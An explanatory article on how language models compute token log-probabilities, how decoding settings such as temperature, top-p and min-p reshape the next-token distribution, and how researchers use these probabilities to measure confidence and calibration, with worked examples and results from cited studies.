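# Token log-probabilities and decoding settings as instruments for studying language models

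## What are token log-probabilities and decoding settings?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every unit of text in its vocabulary, the probability that this unit comes next. A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one unit and appends it to the text, and the two steps repeat until the response is complete. Chatbot users see only the units that were picked, but researchers can often see the probabilities too, which they usually record as logarithms, and they can change the rules for picking units. They use both to study, among other things, how uncertain a model is and how training changed it.

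### From text to log-probabilities

The units are tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, though punctuation marks and fragments of emoji are tokens as well. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the network then produces one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With z(i) for the logit of token i,

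p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting set of probabilities is the next-token distribution.

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example. Suppose the text so far is "Today was sunny. Tomorrow will be", and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet", with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because it would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

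The log-probability of a token, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of its probability. Here the three values are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Logarithms are convenient because of the chain rule of probability: the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. In logarithms the product becomes a sum,

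log P(x1 … xn) = log P(x1) + log P(x2 | x1) + … + log P(xn | x1 … xn−1).

If "sunny" has a log-probability of −0.51 and the full stop after it has one of −0.11 (probability 0.9), the log-probability of the two-token continuation is their sum, −0.62, which is a probability of 0.54. Adding log-probabilities also avoids multiplying hundreds of small numbers, which soon gives a result too small for a computer to store.

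Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Researchers therefore tend to compare texts by their average log-probability per token, or by perplexity, which is the exponential of minus that average. A model that gave every token of a text a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4 on that text, as if it were picking at random among four equally likely tokens at each step.

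Perplexity depends only on the tokens that actually occur in the text. Entropy describes the whole distribution at one position, including the tokens that decoding passed over:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

For three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10, the maximum for three tokens, if all were equally likely. The exponential of 0.90 is about 2.5, which can be interpreted as the effective number of plausible next tokens. Averaging the entropy over many positions before taking the exponential gives the branching factor of a model's output.

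### Base models and post-trained models

The probabilities come from training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides the training of a chat model into three stages. In pretraining, the model runs over an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token. This average is the logarithm of perplexity. Instruction tuning then continues the same procedure on instructions paired with suitable responses. Finally, in preference alignment, the model learns to produce the kind of response that people marked as the better of two.

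A base model has only been pretrained. A post-trained model has been trained further, for example to follow instructions, produce responses that raters prefer or reason at length. All chat models are post-trained. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models small arithmetic problems and told them to output only the final number. The base model, OLMoE-7B, almost never did so in more than 3,000 responses. It added explanations and other text, as a document might. The post-trained Qwen2.5-3B always gave only a number, but the number was usually wrong.

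### Decoding settings

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the example, it yields "sunny" on every run. The resulting sequence may not be the most probable one, because greedy decoding considers only one step at a time. If the most likely token after "sunny" had a probability of 0.3 and the most likely after "cloudy" had 0.9, the sequence starting with "sunny" would have a probability of 0.18 and the one starting with "cloudy" 0.27, but greedy decoding would still choose "sunny". Beam search reduces this problem by extending several partial sequences at once.

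The alternative is to sample, which means drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs, "sunny" would come up about six times in ten and "wet" about one time in ten. Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea to Claude Shannon's work in 1948.

Greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text. Pure sampling sometimes picks odd tokens from the tail of the distribution. Each is improbable, but a real vocabulary has many thousands of them, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that together they hold enough probability for sampling to pick one fairly often. Sampling can also give a wrong answer when the model favours the right one. *CTRL* (Keskar et al., 2019) uses the example of Australia's capital: a well-trained model puts the most probability on Canberra but leaves some on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so a random draw will sometimes pick one of those.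 Most decoding settings are attempts at a compromise between greedy decoding and pure sampling.

**Temperature** is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 the exponent is one half, and the square roots rescale to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Dividing by zero is undefined, so software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

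**Truncation** removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 drops "wet" and leaves 0.67 and 0.33. But hundreds of next words would be reasonable after some texts and only one after others, so a fixed k can't suit them all. For this reason, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p or nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, "sunny" alone falls short at 0.6, but "sunny" and "cloudy" together reach 0.9, so top-p keeps both and drops "wet". Dividing by 0.9 again gives 0.67 and 0.33. On a real vocabulary, Holtzman and colleagues estimate that the kept set ranges from one token to about a thousand.

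*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduces min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. A typical fraction is 0.1, which sets the threshold in the example at 0.06 and keeps all three tokens. Raising the fraction to 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.12 and removes "wet".

The result depends on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. Nguyen and colleagues apply temperature first. In the example, top-p at 0.85 removes "wet" at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 the probabilities of the top two tokens add up to only 0.81, so "wet" stays. In one of their examples, a real model continues a sentence about rainbows that breaks off before the word "light". The probability of "light" is 98.3 percent at temperature 1 and 34.4 percent at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p still keeps "water",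 "moisture" and even "a", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9 and 19.1 percent.

**Repetition penalties** lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Keskar and colleagues divide the logit of each such token by a number θ, and found that greedy decoding with θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthful answers and lack of repetition. If "sunny" had already appeared, this penalty would lower its logit from 1.79 to 1.49 and its probability from 0.6 to 0.53.

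The effect of division depends on the size of the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the original probabilities, as noted above, but the same penalty would then lower the probability of "sunny" to 0.17. Dividing a negative logit by 1.2 would raise it, so code has to handle negative logits separately. Subtraction avoids both problems. The formula in *Parameter details*, a page from OpenAI's early documentation, subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token that has appeared at least once (the presence penalty) and a further amount for each time it has appeared (the frequency penalty). A presence penalty of 0.5 lowers the probability of "sunny" to 0.48, whatever constant is added to all the logits.

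Implementations also differ in which text they check for repeats. Keskar and colleagues' formula covers only tokens the model has generated. In vLLM, a program for running open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), the repetition penalty also covers the prompt, while the presence and frequency penalties do not. The word "sunny" in the example is in the prompt, so in vLLM only the repetition penalty applies to it.

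| Setting | sunny | cloudy | wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own distribution (T = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 on "sunny" | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
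| Presence penalty 0.5 on "sunny" | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

### What a log-probability response looks like

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for programmers, asks the model GPT-4o for the blue heart emoji and its name. A chat window would show the answer as a short line containing the emoji and the words "Blue Heart". The programming interface (API), with log-probabilities switched on, returns the same answer as fourteen tokens, each with its log-probability.

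| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Here | −0.0542 | 94.72% |
| is | −0.0044 | 99.56% |
| the | −0.0000 | 100.0% |
| blue | −0.0013 | 99.87% |
| heart | 0 | 100.0% |
| emoji | 0 | 100.0% |
| and | −0.0383 | 96.24% |
| its | 0 | 100.0% |
| name | −0.0000 | 100.0% |
| colon and two line breaks | −0.1131 | 89.30% |
| first three bytes of the emoji | −0.0905 | 91.35% |
| last byte of the emoji | 0 | 100.0% |
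| Blue | −0.0240 | 97.63% |
| Heart | −0.0000 | 100.0% |

The logprobs add up to −0.326, so the model gave this exact answer a probability of 72.19 percent. The average logprob per token is −0.023, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.02. The remaining 28 percent is spread over other wordings and layouts, and the table shows roughly where they branch off: at the opening word, at "and", around the colon, and at the start of the emoji. None of this reflects uncertainty about which emoji is the blue heart. A good deal of the uncertainty in a chat model's output is likewise about phrasing rather than content.

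The response can also list the most likely alternatives at each position, up to five in the version that the tutorial describes. In one example, OpenAI had GPT-4o-mini sort news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model answered "Art". The log-probabilities correspond to 97.23 percent for "Art" and 1.39 percent for "Sports", with the remaining 1.4 percent or so on tokens that the response did not list. Different tokens can spell the same word, so a researcher has to add up the variants to find the word's probability. In another of the tutorial's examples, "because" appears twice among the top three, at 96.61 and 0.65 percent, probably once without and once with a space in front.

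A researcher can run an open-weight model directly and get the whole distribution. In a Hugging Face developer's post, *[Announcement] Generation*, GPT-2, a base model from 2019, continues the words "Today is" by greedy decoding. It adds "the day when we can". The five tokens have probabilities of 24, 7, 13, 16 and 8 percent, each the highest at its position. The perplexity is 8.0, compared with 1.02 for the emoji answer, and the whole phrase has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Probabilities this low are normal when many continuations are plausible.

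### Scoring text that the model did not write

A researcher can also measure the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a supplied text, rather than to tokens it generated itself. At each position, the model receives the true preceding text, and the researcher records the probability of the token that actually comes next, whether or not the model would have chosen it. This is called teacher forcing, and it comes from pretraining, which feeds the model text in the same way. In vLLM, the "logprobs" option covers generated tokens and "prompt_logprobs" covers supplied ones. Another option makes vLLM output a predetermined sequence while still computing the real log-probabilities.

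In an example from the Hugging Face discussion, GPT-2 received the sentence "One plus one is two". It assigned the second "one" a probability of 49 percent, but the final "two" only 0.2 percent (a logprob of −6.14). Sampling from the first four words would almost never produce this sentence, but teacher forcing gives its probability in a single pass. The same method works for a sentence written by a person, an answer from a different model, or a reply that the model under study would hardly ever give.

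Two technical details cause errors here. The network's output at one position scores the token at the next position, so the scores must be shifted by one position to match their tokens. A user in the same discussion had posted code that left out this shift and paired every score with the wrong token. The first token of a text also has no score unless something precedes it, such as a start-of-document marker.

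### Reading the distribution and changing the settings

One way to use decoding as an instrument is to read the next-token distribution without changing it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". A researcher can classify the sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, without generating any text. The result doesn't depend on chance, because the researcher reads the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

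The other way is to change one setting, hold everything else fixed, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In Grover's study, each model answered the same 240 problems with greedy decoding and then at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, four times each, with no truncation. The two post-trained models' scores stayed about the same across settings, near 30 percent for Mixtral-8x7B and near 12 percent for Qwen2.5-3B. The score of OLMoE-7B, the base model, fell from 5.8 percent with greedy decoding to 3.8 percent at temperature 1. Grover attributes the other two models' stability to instruction tuning. That may be right, but the evidence is thin because the drop amounts to about five problems in 240 and the study had no post-trained version of OLMoE for comparison.

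Experiments that change a decoding setting are harder to interpret than those that only read log-probabilities, because each generated token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next distribution. Once a higher temperature has produced one different token, all later distributions depend on a different text. A change in the final answer therefore combines the direct effect of the setting with the model's response to the altered text. Teacher forcing removes the second effect by feeding the model the same text whatever the setting.

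Researchers can also mix up the two uses by accident. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes two similar outputs, "logits", which are the network's raw values, and "scores", which are those values after the decoding settings have been applied. A researcher who samples with top-p at 0.8 and computes probabilities from the scores will get 0.67 for "sunny" (a logprob of −0.41) instead of the model's 0.6 (−0.51). The same calculation will give "wet" a probability of zero because top-p excluded it.

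## Does a high token probability mean the model is likely to be right?

Sometimes it does. A token's probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next in the text, so it depends on truth only to the extent that true continuations are more likely than false ones. For short factual answers, this can make the probability a useful guide to correctness. But the probability also reflects uncertainty about wording and about what kind of text is being written, which have little to do with whether the answer is right.

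A token can have a low probability because the format of the reply is open, even when no fact is in doubt. In an example from OpenAI's tutorial on log-probabilities, a prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to act as an autocomplete engine and complete the words "My least favorite TV show". The model gives "is" and "My" a probability of 49.25 percent each. The token "is" would continue the sentence, while "My" would restart it so that the reply contains the whole sentence.

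High probabilities can mislead. In another example from the tutorial, GPT-4o reads an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and judges whether the article has enough information to answer certain questions. For two questions that the article covers only in part, the model answers "False" to one with 99.14 percent probability and "True" to the other with 99.59 percent. OpenAI concludes that the probability measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

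### One answer in several phrasings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model has only four possible replies, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney. | 0.28 |
| Canberra. | 0.27 |
| It's Canberra. | 0.24 |
| The capital is Canberra. | 0.21 |

The most probable reply is wrong. The three correct replies each have a low probability, but together they add up to 0.72, so a reply sampled from the model's distribution would name the right city almost three times in four.

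Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this effect in multiple-choice tests. A common way to run such a test is to compute the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the question and take the highest. If the right option is "computer", a model may put much of its probability on "PC", which means the same but is not on the list. Their correction divides the probability of each option by its probability in the same kind of task without the specific question:

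score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | task alone).

An option then no longer gets a low score merely because it is a rare phrase. The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises the probability of the option.

A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), measures the size of the effect as

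SFC = Σ [P(all phrasings of an option) − P(the option as listed)],

where the sum runs over the options. If the list contains only "Sydney" and "Canberra", the example above gives 0.72 − 0.27 = 0.45. The paper also shows when the effect can be ignored. If all the strings outside the list together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options, moving that probability around cannot change the winner. In the example the gap is 0.01 and the outside strings hold 0.45, so the competition can decide the result. A prompt that gets the model to choose from the list reduces the outside probability, but as the paper's title reports, this doesn't always raise accuracy. Some wrong choices have other causes.

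Rewording a prompt can also change how a model splits probability between phrasings with the same meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" are equivalent. One prompt might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt with the same information might give 0.20 and 0.40. The top phrase changes, but the total probability of the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times.

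### A confident first token that is not the answer

Many researchers determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. This works for a base model whose prompt ends in "Answer:", but a post-trained model may start with a stock phrase instead. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 to "The", as in "The correct answer is", 0.03 to "A", 0.01 to "C", and 0.005 each to "B" and "D". Rescaling the four letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives "A" 60 percent. But after the words "The correct answer is", the model might give "C" 90 percent. The 60 percent for "A" describes only the rare replies that start with a bare letter, and the high probability of "The" is not evidence for any of the answers.

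*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found that the readings heavily misrepresented the text. The problem is worst for sensitive questions, where the model may refuse to answer and ranking the answer letters hides the refusal. The readings were also more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers, and showed more selection bias, a preference for certain options whatever their content. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored models both ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The written answers generally scored higher, so first-token scoring had underrated these models.

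Later studies use the same method but control which token they measure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) puts "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, so that a letter is the natural next token. This removes the stock phrase, but it also measures the model in a format that it might not have used. For free-form answers, a researcher can let the model write its reply and then measure the first token that carries content. Neither approach helps much when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has already settled the answer and made the answer token nearly certain.

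### From token probabilities to a confidence score

Researchers have several ways to turn these readings into one number per answer. The simplest is the **sequence probability**, the product of the token probabilities, which depends on the length of the answer and on its phrasing. The **length-normalised probability** corrects for length by taking the root that matches the number of tokens, n:

P(y | x)^(1/n),

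where x is the question and y the answer. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity. Some studies use the ordinary average of the token probabilities instead.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a doubtful word among easy ones. Take the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney", count each word as a token, and suppose that "Sydney", the only word that matters, has a probability of 0.30 and every other word 0.99. The sequence probability is 0.29, but the geometric mean is 0.81 and the ordinary average is 0.88.

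**Answer-token entropy** avoids the filler by reading a single position. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, let the model answer by greedy decoding, skip whitespace, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", and take the 100 most probable tokens at the first position with content. After rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, they compute the entropy H and define first-token confidence as

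φ = 1 − H / log 100.

φ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. It is not the probability that the model is right, since an even split between two tokens, which might be rival answers, gives φ = 0.85.

**P(True)** turns the question round. The researcher shows the model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records

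P("True" | question, proposed answer, request for a verdict).

The phrasing of the answer matters less here because the scored token is the same for every answer.

**Semantic entropy** deals with phrasing by grouping. The researcher samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language-inference model usually decides. The probability of a group C can be its share of the samples or, in a version that Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, describe, the sum of the length-normalised probabilities of its members, rescaled so that all groups sum to 1. Semantic entropy is then

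SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

For the four replies about Australia, the entropy over separate strings is 1.38, almost the maximum for four possibilities. Grouping the replies by meaning leaves two groups, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. This lowers the entropy to 0.59, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about how to word the answer "Canberra".

### How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones

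There are two common tests of such a score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and computes

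ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 percent right, its ECE is 0.3.

A score can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. A score of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one would give a perfect AUROC but an ECE of about 0.49. If every answer scored 0.5 instead, the ECE would be perfect and the AUROC would be 0.5.

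Gabriel and Wang tested whether token probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They ran three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions with short answers. A larger model judged whether the answers were correct. For comparison, they also sampled ten answers per question and measured what share agreed in meaning with the greedy answer, and they asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

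| Questions and model | First-token confidence (AUROC) | Agreement in meaning (AUROC) | Stated confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA, Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

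First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six cases, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. But first-token confidence needs one generated answer instead of eleven. It also captures much of the same information as agreement in meaning, since the average correlation between them was 0.67 and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021.

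The comparison probably favours the first-token score somewhat. With ten samples, agreement can take only eleven values, so many answers tie, which lowers its AUROC. The samples were also drawn at a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95, which sharpened the distribution, while the first-token score used the model's own probabilities. Gabriel and Wang did not test sequence probability or P(True), and all the answers were short. They also warn that their score will miss confident falsehoods. Sampling has the same weakness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect agreement score.

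*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on both ranking and calibration. Sixteen of them were tested on answers the model gave without written reasoning. The results for two small models on TriviaQA show how much the order of the methods can change. In the table, the Deg method scores how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

| Score | Qwen3-4B: AUROC | Qwen3-4B: ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE |
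|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

P(True) is the best method for ranking answers on Qwen3-4B but does no better than chance on Llama-3.2-3B, where methods that compare samples do far better. Mean token entropy on Llama-3.2-3B has a low expected calibration error (ECE) but ranks answers poorly, while perplexity on Qwen3-4B ranks them well but has a very high ECE. The ECE figures need some caution because perplexity and entropy are not probabilities, so their ECE depends on how they are converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

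Across all their measures and the four Qwen and Llama models, Ou and colleagues rank Deg and a related method first and sequence probability next. The task matters as much as the model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Qwen3-4B's AUROC was 0.64 for P(True), but only 0.48 for sequence probability and 0.47 for semantic entropy, both about chance. These two methods may have failed because programs that do the same thing can share few tokens, and a language-inference model can't reliably tell that they are equivalent. The estimates are also rough because there are so few problems.

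### Calibration before and after post-training

Many studies since OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 have found that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes their calibration worse even when it makes their answers better. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the GPT-4 report for this pattern.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on MMLU with six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and a post-trained version. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, they gave the post-trained models the questions both as plain text and as a chat. Average accuracy rose from 68 percent in the base models to 72 percent in the post-trained models with plain text and 73 percent with the chat format. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 and 0.22,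 respectively, so most of the increase came from post-training. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

For free-form answers, using the base model's probabilities can recover much of the calibration lost in post-training. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained models questions, then used teacher forcing to measure each answer's average token probability under the corresponding base model, which served as the confidence score. On TriviaQA, scoring the same answers with the base model instead of the post-trained model reduced the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo2-7B. But on Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions, the same method still left an ECE between 0.23 and 0.32.

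A response's average token probability depends on its wording as well as the answer it gives. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured calibration over meanings. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, reduced each to a short answer using text matching or another language model, and grouped the answers that matched. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all the evaluations, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

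Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why a base model should be calibrated about meanings even though its training scored only tokens. Suppose that, on all the questions where a model puts 70 percent of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of the top answer on those questions would reduce the average negative log-probability of the true text, which pretraining minimises. If the change is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. It is an assumption that real models have already made all the easy improvements.

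For the change to be easy, the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. This leads to two predictions. The first is that reinforcement learning and similar methods can break calibration, because they don't minimise the same quantity. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The second is that written reasoning can break calibration, because the model cannot predict in advance which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned through grade-school problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy justified.

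The evidence fits the theory well, but the theory does not predict how much a given kind of post-training will hurt calibration. Part of the overconfidence may come from the loss of diversity after post-training, since less varied samples agree more often. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* also points to incentives. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains.

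Rescaling the probabilities with a single number can correct some of the damage. Tan and colleagues fitted one temperature to the post-trained models' probabilities, using answers already marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA this reduced the ECE to 0.02, 0.09 and 0.03 for the same three models, slightly better than using the base model. Lamb and colleagues found that a fitted temperature also improves both calibration and ranking when the score comes from groups of sampled answers. Such studies often sample at a fixed temperature such as 0.5, which turns a 60–40 split between two tokens into about 69–31, exaggerating agreement. The fitted temperature also did better than a method that learns a separate temperature for each token, which Lamb and colleagues argue overfits to filler words.

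### Asking the model how confident it is

A researcher can also ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "high confidence", which doesn't require access to token probabilities. In 2023 Tian and colleagues reported that this stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities of post-trained models, and some later results agree. On Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues found an ECE of 0.27 for the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for its average token probability. On TriviaQA the two were almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.17. But stated confidence tends to be worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, as in five of the six cases that Gabriel and Wang tested. If a model gives "90" for most answers and "80" for the rest, a researcher can't use those numbers to rank the answers within either group.

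Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried a harder test, asking models for their confidence in all four options of an MMLU question, including the three wrong ones. For post-trained models in the chat format, the average ECE was about 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for P(True). Since only one option in four is right, a model would get an error of 0.61 by claiming 86 percent confidence in every option. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from the user, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal phrases. Showing the model its answer as if the user had written it therefore reduces overconfidence without any training. The difference also shows that P(True) depends on how the researcher frames the question, even though it is a measured probability.

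Training can improve stated confidence a great deal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to give a confidence p with each answer, using a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest when p = q, so the model earns most by stating its real chance of success. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 34.5 percent before training and 35.8 percent after.

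In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state its probability of error, using targets converted from a sampling-based measure of uncertainty. On the kinds of question used in training, the ECE fell from 42 to 7 percent and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data, the ECE fell from 32 to 3 percent, but the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.67. A version trained on whether each answer was right had a similar AUROC on both, but its ECE on the mathematics was 33 percent, no better than before training. Good calibration on familiar kinds of question may therefore not carry over to new ones.

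Even after such training, stated confidence often bunches at a few high values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning reduces the bunching. In one test on competition mathematics, this cut the ECE from 22.7 to 11.0 percent.

### Measuring a probability or asking for a judgement

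To find out whether a model has learned a grammatical rule, a researcher can compare the log-probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect one, or ask the model which is grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that the models' judgements were generally worse than the direct measurements, and that the two agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. A model that fails when asked may therefore still have learned the rule. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compared the approaches on word prediction and grammaticality. It found that smaller models can fail to answer a question about a sentence, which is a task in itself, while still giving the correct sentence the higher probability.

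Direct measurement works best for comparing two sentences that differ in a single word, because the effects of length and style largely cancel out. It is a poor test of whether a claim is true, since clumsy wording can make a true sentence improbable and frequent repetition can make a false one probable. P(True) is a better choice for claims, provided the researcher has first checked on known cases that the model can judge whether a claim is true. Llama-3.2-3B could not do this on TriviaQA.

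For short factual answers, the probability of the first content token or of the whole sequence takes little compute to obtain and can rank answers by likely correctness about as well as sampling. Sequence probability did poorly on Llama-3.2-3B, however, so this needs checking for each model. For longer answers, researchers should sample several answers and group them by meaning, which works even without log-probabilities if they count the answers in each group. Researchers who need percentages that match actual accuracy should fit a temperature on marked answers from the same task or, if they have none, score the text with the base model. Stated confidence is mainly useful for models trained to give it, or when an interface returns only text and repeated sampling would cost too much.

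## Where could a response have gone differently?

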